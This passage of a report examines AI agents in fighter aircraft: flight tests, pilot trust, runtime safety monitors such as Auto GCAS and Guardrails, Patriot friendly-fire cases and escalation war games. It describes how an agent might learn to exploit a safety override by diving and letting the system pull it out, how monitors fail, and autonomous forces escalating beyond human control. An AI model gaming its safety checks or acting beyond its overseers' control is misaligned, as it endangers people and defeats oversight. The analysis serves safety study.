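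In six attacks on a stationary virtual target, the agent flew much as it had in simulation until it reached the target. Training engagements had ended at that point, but in the air the drone flew straight through the target and, in three of the six attacks, maneuvered aggressively to get it back in view.

The agent had never trained for that moment. Fights in the AlphaDogfight Trials also ended as soon as one aircraft had no health left, so an agent trained in them would never have practiced what to do next. In real combat, there may be debris, a second enemy or a wingman close by in the seconds after a kill. Testers should therefore check how training episodes ended, then let the agent fly past that point.

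The researchers also found that the agent had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second but received only 10 to 20 in earlier flight tests. A fighter flying at 850 feet per second would travel 17 feet between updates at 50 updates a second, and 85 feet at 10.

### Real sensors, standard fighters and pairs of jets

Agents in earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated information about their targets. In April 2026, an agent in the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to maneuver against a real T-38 jet. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights of this program, HAVE HEAT. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but does not measure its distance directly, so the agent had much less information than Falco, which received exact positions. However, moving into position to intercept another aircraft is simpler than a dogfight.

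The X-62A has also been used to test safety limits. *HAVE HOLIDAYS*, a program that ran alongside the intercepts, tested rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights of a similar system in September 2024.

There is only one X-62A, and testing is slow. Between September 2023 and May 2024, it made about two dozen flights like the first dogfight, Copp reported. The VENOM program should speed this up by fitting a group of standard F-16s with a kit that lets agents control the jets and their sensors without changing their core software. These F-16s fly from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and DARPA plans to use them to test multiple agents and, later, several aircraft at once.

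Saab, the Swedish manufacturer, has flown its own agents on the Gripen E, an operational fighter, in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (November 2026) reports that the agents had trained for millions of simulated flight hours, and that the Gripen's software design let Saab install them without a special test aircraft. This is again a company's account, and it includes no scores.

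Other tests have used uncrewed aircraft. In December 2025, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two BQM-177A jets, which the US Navy normally uses as targets, over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. Shield AI (2026) reports that the jets defended patrol positions against simulated attackers, with a virtual F-18 taking part. The War Zone reported a related Skunk Works test in 2024, in which an airborne human controller directed AI-enabled L-29 jets in a mock air-to-air mission.

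On October 26, 2026, two uncrewed FQ-44A jets flew in formation and carried out tactics against simulated or notional threats beyond visual range.

The Air Force flew two Collaborative Combat Aircraft as a team for the first time, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) attributes the news to a statement by Shield AI, whose software flew both jets. The flight took place over the Nevada Test and Training Range, where an operator on the ground gave general instructions but did not have to guide the jets continuously, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). That article's headline describes dogfight maneuvers, but the two jets were practicing for combat at longer range.

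With no safety pilot on board, nobody can feel when an approach is too aggressive or a turn goes into negative g. Engineers would have to find these problems in the flight data or hear about them from pilots flying nearby.

An uncrewed jet can also change agents in the air. In February 2026, an FQ-44A prototype switched between Hivemind and a rival program, Lattice, during one flight, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). Anduril makes both Lattice and the jet. An enemy who had studied one agent's habits could end up fighting the other in an identical aircraft. A human wingman also wouldn't know which agent he was flying with unless he was told about the switch.

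### Measuring pilots' trust in flight

General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, warned that pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless they were fully satisfied that the aircraft were safe to fly with. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of trust during real flights.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) tested nine pilots in nine in-flight dogfight scenarios. Each pilot managed a mission while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft. The researchers recorded how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they checked on it and their mental workload, and compared these measures with traditional trust questionnaires.

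Such measures can show how much a pilot trusts an agent, but not whether that trust is justified. A pilot who rarely checks on the agent may have learned that it is reliable, or he may be careless. Highland and colleagues leave it to future work to distinguish appropriate trust from too much or too little.

In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2024), six Test Pilot School students rated how appropriately an agent behaved in dogfights against easy, medium and hard opponents. A human pilot carried out the agent's directions. The ratings varied with the difficulty of the opponent, so a pilot who has seen an agent in only one kind of fight may judge it differently in another. Six raters are too few to support many further conclusions.

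*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring an agent and doing other work. During live combat maneuvers, the system improved pilots' performance, lowered their mental workload and raised their trust in the agent. However, the agents only appeared to be in control of the aircraft. More trust is also an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy. A useful follow-up would have the agent occasionally make a dangerous move and test whether pilots using the system notice it sooner than pilots without it.

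Shield AI's debriefs were more relevant to the problem of unfamiliar tactics. The company asked test pilots whether they could anticipate the agent's decisions and whether they could understand them, but it has not published their answers.

### What peacetime limits hide

The stop rule in Shield AI's tests would have prevented Falco's attack even if no rule had mentioned guns. Two F-16s closing head-on at 1,700 feet per second, both turning away at nine g, have to start turning about 3,300 feet from each other to stay 1,000 feet apart. That is just beyond the range of the contest's gun. Before an agent that accepted as much risk as Falco could fire, it would have had to turn away or the fight would have stopped.

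Good behavior in these flights is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would behave in war, when an air force would presumably relax the limits. If the agent learned the limits in training, engineers would have to retrain it, and the new policy would have no flight record. If a safety pilot or a trip system enforced them, removing them would leave the policy unchanged, but it would keep flying in situations where every test had stopped.

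Virtual opponents partly get around this. The drone in the interception study flew through a virtual target, and the missiles in Have Remy could not hurt anyone. Testers could let an agent in a real F-16 make head-on attacks on a virtual one with no minimum distance. This would show whether the tactic works under real aerodynamics and structural limits, but not how well the agent can aim with real sensors or what a human pilot would do when he saw the attack coming.

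## Tests of systems that hold an aircraft within safety limits

Nobody can test an agent in every situation it might meet. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that traditional methods may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing to show that an autonomous controller is safe. Engineers can instead use runtime assurance, in which a separate system monitors the aircraft in flight and overrides any command that would break a set limit, such as a minimum altitude. This doesn't require predicting the agent's moves or knowing the reasons for them. Air forces already use the same idea to protect human pilots.

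### The automatic pull-up on the F-16

The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s in the fall of 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots fly into the ground when they black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too much on a target. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to.

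Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain, as Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level, pulls up at five g and returns control to the pilot. Pilots can override it or switch it off.

By April 2022, the Air Force Safety Center had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The F-22 figure is less certain, because Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* calls only one of the three cases completely confirmed. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in the 12 F-16s.

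Before the system entered service, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those pull-ups were typical, the true failure rate is very probably below one in 560 pull-ups.

More militaries are adopting the ground collision avoidance system. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will soon install it on its F-16s.

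### Why pilots came to trust it

Pilots resisted the system at first because they didn't want to give up control and feared it would interfere when they were in no danger. Many changed their minds after it saved its first life, according to Service to America Medals, an awards program for US federal employees. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in that first save, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before the plane would have hit the ground.

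The designers had expected this resistance. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision, which came last even though it was the system's whole purpose.

To learn how long the system could wait, test pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers could then set the automatic pull-up to start after that point but before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. They called the time between these two points the nuisance budget and measured it in seconds, whereas earlier designers had used height above the ground.

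Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. The pilots also valued its reliability, its familiar pull-up maneuver and the two chevrons on the head-up display that move toward each other as the system gets closer to taking control. These pilots knew the system unusually well, so their views may not be typical.

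Later studies examined pilots who used the system in service. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer study. A survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors* (2019), found a strong relationship between how useful pilots considered the system and how they used it, though a survey like this can't easily show which came first.

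Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively and misuse it as a combat tool. The chevrons could encourage this by showing a pilot exactly how much room is left.

A trained agent could also learn to rely on the safety system. Hobbs and colleagues note that designers can run such a system during training as well as afterward. If the agent loses no reward when the system takes over, it may learn to dive at the ground and let the system pull it out. Deducting reward for every takeover should discourage this. A pilot may need Auto GCAS once in a career, while an agent with this habit might trigger it in every fight, so a failure rate of one in 560 that would be excellent for the pilot would be poor for the agent.

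### How Guardrails works

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, by Andrew Singletary and three colleagues, presents Guardrails, a system that can supervise a human or an agent. It takes over gradually, whereas Auto GCAS takes the controls away completely.

Guardrails starts from a safety function, h(x), where x is the state of the aircraft, including its position, altitude and attitude. The aircraft is within its limits as long as h is zero or more. For an altitude floor, h is the height above the floor. If there are several limits, Guardrails uses the smallest h.

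An aircraft with a positive h may still be unable to stay within the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who is still at the minimum safe distance from the lead aircraft but is closing too fast to avoid a collision. Guardrails therefore also needs a backup maneuver that returns the aircraft to a safe condition. The flight tests used a level 180-degree turn.

Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup maneuver now. The smallest value that h would reach along that path is the remaining margin, m. (The full definition also requires the maneuver to end in a state known to be safe.) Guardrails then sends the aircraft a mixture of two commands:

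(1 − λ) × desired command + λ × backup command

where λ = e^(−βm) while m is positive and λ = 1 when it reaches zero. The constant β sets how close to the limit the takeover happens. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot or agent has full control.

If the backup maneuver works from the aircraft's present state, it will still work a moment after the aircraft starts it. The aircraft therefore stays safe whatever else it does until m reaches zero, as long as it flies the backup maneuver from then on.

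### A dive toward the floor

Suppose an agent is diving at 30 degrees and a steady 800 feet per second, so it loses 400 feet of height every second. The floor is 18,700 feet, as in one of the flight tests. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the backup maneuver is a wings-level pull-up at four g instead of a turn.

In the model that Singletary and colleagues use for wings-level flight, the nose rises at a rate of

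(g / V) × (n − cos θ)

where V is the speed, n is the load on the aircraft in g, θ is the angle of the dive and g is 32.2 feet per second squared. Adding up the height lost until the aircraft is level gives

(V² / g) × ln[(n − cos 30°) / (n − 1)] = 19,900 × ln(3.134 / 3) ≈ 870 feet

If the pull-up takes half a second to begin, the aircraft loses another 200 feet, so the backup maneuver needs 1,070 feet. At an altitude of 21,000 feet, h is 2,300 feet but m is only 1,230 feet.

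The agent wants to continue the dive, which takes a steady command of 0.87 g. With β at 0.005 per foot, Guardrails would send these commands:

| Height above floor (h) | Margin (m) | λ | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 1,230 ft | 0.002 | 0.9 g |
| 1,570 ft | 500 ft | 0.08 | 1.1 g |
| 1,270 ft | 200 ft | 0.37 | 2.0 g |
| 1,170 ft | 100 ft | 0.61 | 2.8 g |
| 1,070 ft | 0 ft | 1 | 4.0 g |

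Each row assumes the aircraft is still diving at 30 degrees. In practice, the earlier commands would have raised the nose, so the backup would need less height and the margin would shrink more slowly. A monitor that checked only h would do nothing at 1,000 feet above the floor, where a four-g pull-up is already too late.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prediction. If the aircraft were diving 10 percent faster than the model assumed, it would need about 200 feet more than predicted and would drop below the floor. The Guardrails model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and does not predict changes in speed.

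### Fourteen tests with a human pilot

Between September 9 and 20, 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that DARPA used for its AI dogfights. They completed 14 test points on five flights and counted all 14 as successes. A human pilot flew every test, so the results don't show how Guardrails and an AI agent would work together.

In one test, the pilot pulled back hard on the stick to demand far more than the four g allowed. Guardrails capped the command, but the measured load still exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model. The lower limit in this test was 0.2 g. A limit like that would have stopped the agent in the Have Remy missile tests from pushing into its negative-g turn, even though nobody had predicted the maneuver, and even if it had been the best way to escape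 the missile.

In another test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then through the floor. The aircraft stayed between them, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. While he kept trying to descend through the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down because λ kept rising and falling. The researchers could have reduced the bobbing by making the takeover stronger, but they wanted the pilot to keep more control.

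Guardrails also enforced a geofence, a virtual boundary around forbidden airspace. When the pilot flew straight at the boundary, Guardrails turned the aircraft to fly alongside it. He then tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the boundary, without success. The last test combined the geofence with altitude and g limits, and the pilot tried repeatedly to break them for ten minutes.

These deliberate attacks are more convincing evidence than 14 ordinary flights would be. Guardrails handles a command the same way whoever sends it, but an agent may send 50 commands a second and respond to the bobbing in ways a pilot would not. If the tests count as independent trials, 14 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 19 percent.

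The Go experiments suggest a harder test. Researchers could train an agent rewarded only for breaking the limits, in a simulator that models the aircraft in more detail than Guardrails does. The agent could try millions of attacks, including ones that would not occur to a test pilot.

### A hazard analysis for a neural-network wingman

Hobbs and colleagues looked for dangers in a system before anyone had built it. They imagined a flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman's aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. Runtime assurance keeps the wingman from hitting the lead or leaving the test area.

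The analysts start with the accidents they want to prevent and a diagram of who controls what. For each command in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or too short a time. They then work out how each dangerous case could happen and write a safety requirement to prevent it.

A safety system can also cause accidents. A pull-up that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground is dangerous if another aircraft is just above it, and one that ends too soon leaves the aircraft descending.

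Have Leash would have two safeguards besides runtime assurance. If the aircraft left a restricted set of flight conditions, its own safety trips would switch off both the network and the runtime assurance. A safety pilot could also take over at any time. An uncrewed combat jet would have no safety pilot, and an air force might loosen the trips to let it maneuver harder.

The test would also take place in daylight and good weather, with no other traffic nearby except an aircraft taking photographs. The lead pilot would have to fly a planned maneuver predictably. This last condition matters most for air combat, because runtime assurance doesn't need to predict what the agent will do but must still predict where everything it might hit will be. That is easy for terrain, which doesn't move, and manageable for a lead aircraft on a planned course. It is harder for an enemy in a dogfight, who has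 good reason to be unpredictable.

Keeping aircraft apart is therefore harder than enforcing an altitude floor, and Guardrails did not attempt it. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, combined separation with a geofence, but only in simulation. Their mathematical guarantee assumes no limit on how hard the aircraft can maneuver, and they note that simple ways of adding such limits lose the guarantee. Guardrails handles these limits better because it checks a backup maneuver that the aircraft can fly.

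Lockheed Martin and the US government have also developed an automatic system to prevent midair collisions and combined it with Auto GCAS. The Air Force Research Laboratory has said that a gap in the data link is the only technical problem keeping the combined system out of service. A working link would let friendly aircraft share their positions, but an enemy aircraft would not share its own.

### Limits don't make a good combat pilot

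Runtime assurance can enforce a limit only if a computer can calculate, from the aircraft's sensor data, how close the aircraft is to breaking it. This is possible for altitude, g-load and the distance to a border or another aircraft, but no comparable formula exists for sound tactics. An agent could stay above the minimum altitude, below four g and at least 1,000 feet from every other aircraft, and still leave its wingman undefended or fire at a friendly jet.

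Some rules about weapons do fit this form. A monitor could block firing outside a set area or without a human's consent. But to enforce a rule such as "fire only at enemy aircraft", the monitor would need a system that can recognize an enemy, and it would be only as reliable as that system. Restraint is even harder to enforce, because whether to let a damaged opponent escape depends on orders and circumstances that can't be determined from the aircraft's position or speed.

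### What safety limits cost in a fight

An opponent who knows the agent's limits can exploit them. In the dive above, a four-g limit forces the agent to begin its pull-up 1,070 feet above the floor. An opponent who can pull nine g needs only about 530 feet, so he could continue the same dive for another 540 feet. If the floor applies only to the agent, he could also go below it and be safe from pursuit.

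When the safety system takes over, an opponent who knows the backup maneuver can predict roughly where the aircraft will be during the four-g pull-up, which lasts about four seconds. Designers could make the aircraft's path less predictable by choosing at random between several maneuvers that would all work, such as a left and a right turn. Guardrails instead chooses the shorter turn, which an opponent could work out.

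Limits set by the real ground give the opponent less of an advantage, because the opponent can't fly through the ground either. Auto GCAS also acts so late that the pilot loses little useful maneuvering room. Guardrails acted relatively far from the floor in the tests, and Singletary and colleagues list this as something to improve.

The peacetime separation rule leaves almost no room for a head-on attack, and even a much looser limit would weaken it. Suppose that two aircraft close at 1,700 feet per second, the opponent flies straight, and the agent can turn away at nine g. The minimum passing distance decides how long the agent can keep firing under the AlphaDogfight scoring rule:

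| Minimum passing distance | Range at which the agent must turn | Share of a full pass's damage done by then |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 3,100 ft | none |
| 250 ft | 2,200 ft | 10% |
| 100 ft | 1,400 ft | 40% |
| 50 ft | 1,000 ft | 64% |

Even with a minimum separation of 100 feet, the agent gives up more than half the damage it would otherwise do. If the opponent turns toward the same side just as hard instead of flying straight, the agent gains no sideways distance, so it would have to turn away much earlier to guarantee any separation. An air force that wants its aircraft to fight as Falco did would have to accept some risk of collision, and decide how much, without a guarantee of separation.

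Loosening the limits for war also changes the system that engineers tested. An overshoot of half a g is harmless when the limit is four g and the F-16's structure can take about nine. If the wartime limit is nine, the same overshoot could damage the aircraft. A lower altitude floor leaves less room for errors in speed or the terrain map.

Engineers can test part of the wartime system in peacetime. The floor in the Guardrails flights was only a set altitude, more than three miles above sea level. Engineers could keep that floor, switch to wartime settings, let the agent dive freely toward it, and measure how far below it the aircraft goes. Testing the g limit this way would be less safe, because any overshoot would strain a real aircraft.

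## Accidents, close encounters and war games: what happens outside the test range

There is no public record of an AI agent flying a fighter in a real dogfight, and the latest news is still of tests. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes a collaborative combat aircraft firing a missile over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only in software. The evidence about what such aircraft might do in service is therefore indirect, and comes from older automated weapons, a prototype crash, collisions that human pilots caused, and war games.

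### How Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets

The Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies each object the radar finds by flight path and other features. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

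The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first accident. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which answers coded radio challenges from friendly forces, had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the crew no warning. At about 18,000 feet, the pilot began a normal descent. The descent happened to match the flight profile that the Patriot's computer used to recognize anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars like the Patriot's.

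The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules for self-defense allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Other safeguards were missing that night. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

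After this, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and investigated both incidents, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this contributed to the second shootdown. Radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's account, the interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

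### What the reviews found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense in the war a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about one in 20,000. But because there were only nine real targets, those two mistakes made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US units. When any automated weapon operates in crowded airspace, with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of its shots.

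The crews had little chance of anticipating the mistake. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of Army tests had shown the computer misclassifying aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem, operators were not taught about it in training, and crews went to war believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Ministry of Defence found that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognize false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

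Hawley had warned of this kind of accident in an unpublished paper in 1992. He argues that people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, because they stop checking it and then have to make sense of a crisis from scratch. The general who asked for his investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Army bought its software. It argues that the malfunction came from a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who programmed it, and that a better organizational culture could not have prevented it. The two explanations are largely compatible, since such a disconnect would keep operators from learning about a known fault.

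The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but this can be a disadvantage when missiles arrive quickly. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense, which Hawley says in effect removed them from combat. The Army later taught crews to question the computer, but Hawley still saw similar mistakes in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

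A human supervising a dogfighting agent would have much less time than the Patriot crew, who had a minute, because a head-on pass takes less than two seconds from the edge of gun range. Investigators would also have a harder job, because a neural network has no list of criteria like the one the UK board could examine in the Patriot's case. The board concluded that the Patriot's criteria for identifying a missile were far too broad for the weapons Iraq was known to have.

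The Tornado's loss also suggests a danger to the agent's own aircraft. If friendly air defenses identify objects partly by how they fly, their computers and crews might misidentify a jet that flies unlike any crewed aircraft. Air forces could measure this risk in exercises before sending such a jet to war.

Friendly fire is also a problem between fighters. An American F-16 went down near Iran on December 4, 2026, and Gordon (2026) reports in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* that another American fighter is thought to have shot it down. This early assessment may change. A fair test of an AI agent would compare its rate of friendly fire with that of human pilots in similar conditions, rather than with zero.

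### A prototype that miscalculated its own weight

On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a General Atomics airport in the California desert. AIAA's *GA-ASI YFQ-42A CCA Prototype Crashes During California Test Flight* (2026) cites a report that calls it the first known flight mishap of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft program. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The company and the Air Force reviewed the crash together. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company corrected the software, and flights resumed in May.

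An autopilot like this carries out maneuvers and keeps them within the aircraft's limits, but it does not choose tactics, so the crash is no evidence about self-taught agents. It does show that an ordinary error in the software any agent would depend on can crash an aircraft. An agent could choose a safe turn and still crash if the autopilot has the wrong weight for the aircraft.

In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander told Trimble (2026) that the company's standard autopilot, used on slower drones that do not maneuver hard, had flown close to 700,000 sorties. The new autopilot, designed for fighter-like turns, had flown about 43. Even 43 perfect flights would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 7 percent per flight. Alexander said the customer wanted the company to move quickly and that it was doing so.

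### Two collisions that human pilots caused

Human pilots outside the training range also take risks that their own rules forbid. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese J-8 fighter intercepted a US Navy EP-3, a slow propeller aircraft collecting intelligence off the Chinese island of Hainan. The two collided, killing the Chinese pilot, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan with 24 people on board. The United States said the fighter had made several very close passes while the EP-3 flew straight and level, but China said the EP-3 had suddenly turned into the fighter. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after the United States wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission.

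On March 14, 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the jets dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it before one hit its propeller. Its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control while maneuvering sharply.

In both cases, the governments disagreed about which aircraft had done what, and each treated the other's flying as evidence of its intentions. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said the day after the Black Sea collision that the Russians' aggressive flying was intentional but that he did not yet know whether the contact was. The maneuver could have been an attack, a warning that went wrong or poor flying, and the drone's video was not enough to tell which.

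An agent's risky flying would be even harder to interpret than a Russian pilot's. The pilot knows what he meant to do, and his commanders can ask him, though they may lie about his answer.

The rules for such encounters also have a gap for uncrewed aircraft. *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), from CNAS, a Washington research institute, argues that the Russian pilots would have violated the 1972 US-Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the American aircraft had had a crew. The agreement is meant to prevent collisions and provocative maneuvers between the two countries' ships and aircraft. CNAS wants the United States and China to extend their own agreements to uncrewed craft. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which countries would share information about military systems that use machine learning.

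### War games with autonomous forces

Researchers have used war games to study what might happen when both sides have autonomous weapons. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, describes a game set in a future Asia. China was the dominant power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Wong's team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause a conflict to escalate just as fast.

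Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they used the settings to send messages, giving machines more freedom to act when they wanted to show resolve. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken can frighten his opponent by throwing away his steering wheel, because he can then no longer swerve.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The study concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. It also suggests crewed forces may deter enemies better than uncrewed ones, although allies may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment.

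RAND calls the study exploratory, and a single game can't show how often autonomous forces would escalate a real crisis. Even if escalation occurred in only one game out of 20, it could occur in the first. The players' choices also depend on who they are and on the scenario the designers wrote. The machines in a game like this presumably behave as the game's designers imagine they would, whereas Falco's designers did not choose its tactic.

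Comparing how often crewed and uncrewed forces escalate would take many games. If crewed forces escalated half of all crises and uncrewed forces a quarter, researchers would need about 55 games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. War on the Rocks, a national security website, argues that even one or two games are worth playing, partly because they show how players reach their decisions. The RAND game, for example, produced a believable path to escalation, which planners can now look for elsewhere.

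Newer games have used more players or different machines, but they are further from air combat. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, added remotely operated and fully autonomous ground vehicles to a commercial tabletop game to study how they would perform in small battles, not whether a crisis would spread. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that varied what experienced players knew about a rival's AI. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis with those of language models, which produce text and do not fly aircraft.

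In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), AI programs played both sides of a war game about a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. League and Dawson argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. This matters for anyone who hopes to use such programs as cheap substitutes for human players, because researchers can run thousands of games to measure how often the programs escalate, but not how often people would.

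### From a strange maneuver to a shot

The collisions and war games suggest one way an unfamiliar tactic could start a fight neither government wants. Suppose a crewed fighter intercepts an uncrewed jet over disputed water, and the jet turns straight toward the fighter and holds its course, as Falco would.

The pilot can only judge this by what human pilots do. Suppose he thinks that one such encounter in 100 is a real attack. He expects an attacker to fly straight at him half the time, and a pilot who means no harm to do so one time in 100. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that he is under attack is then

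(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

One maneuver has raised his estimate from 1 percent to 34 percent. But if the agent flies this way in half of all its encounters, whatever its orders, he learns nothing from the maneuver and the correct estimate is still 1 percent. He could know that only if he had watched the agent before. Familiarity is dangerous too, because a pilot who has learned to ignore head-on passes will also ignore a real attack.

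He has little time to ask anyone, because two jets that start ten nautical miles apart and close at 1,700 feet per second pass each other in about 36 seconds. The Patriot crew had longer and still fired at a friendly aircraft. If the second jet also has an agent on board, that agent can respond within a tenth of a second, before any human has noticed the problem.

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND study, describes what might follow on a larger scale. Once events move faster than political leaders can decide, the leaders lose the time to exchange messages and look for a way out. A country that fears losing at machine speed may also attack first. Laird adds that machines programmed to exploit every opportunity may treat a pause in the fighting as a weakness when the enemy meant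 it as an offer to stop. A reward that counts only kills and losses would not train an agent to treat the pause any differently. CNAS (2021) warns that the same loss of control could make a war harder to end.

Meanwhile, the first country cannot explain why its aircraft acted as it did. Its commanders may not have ordered any threat, and its engineers can't find the reason by examining the network. They could replay the encounter in a simulator, but that takes time, and an enemy has no reason to believe the result. The Davis Center's *Race Against AI* describes a crisis exercise in which players faced this problem. With 50 seconds left before an automated missile launch, they shouted, "How do we signal that this is an error?"

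CNAS proposes agreeing on such a signal in advance, so that a country can announce that it has lost control of an uncrewed aircraft. But an attacker could send the signal too, and CNAS notes that scenario exercises suggest such agreements may not work in a full-blown crisis.

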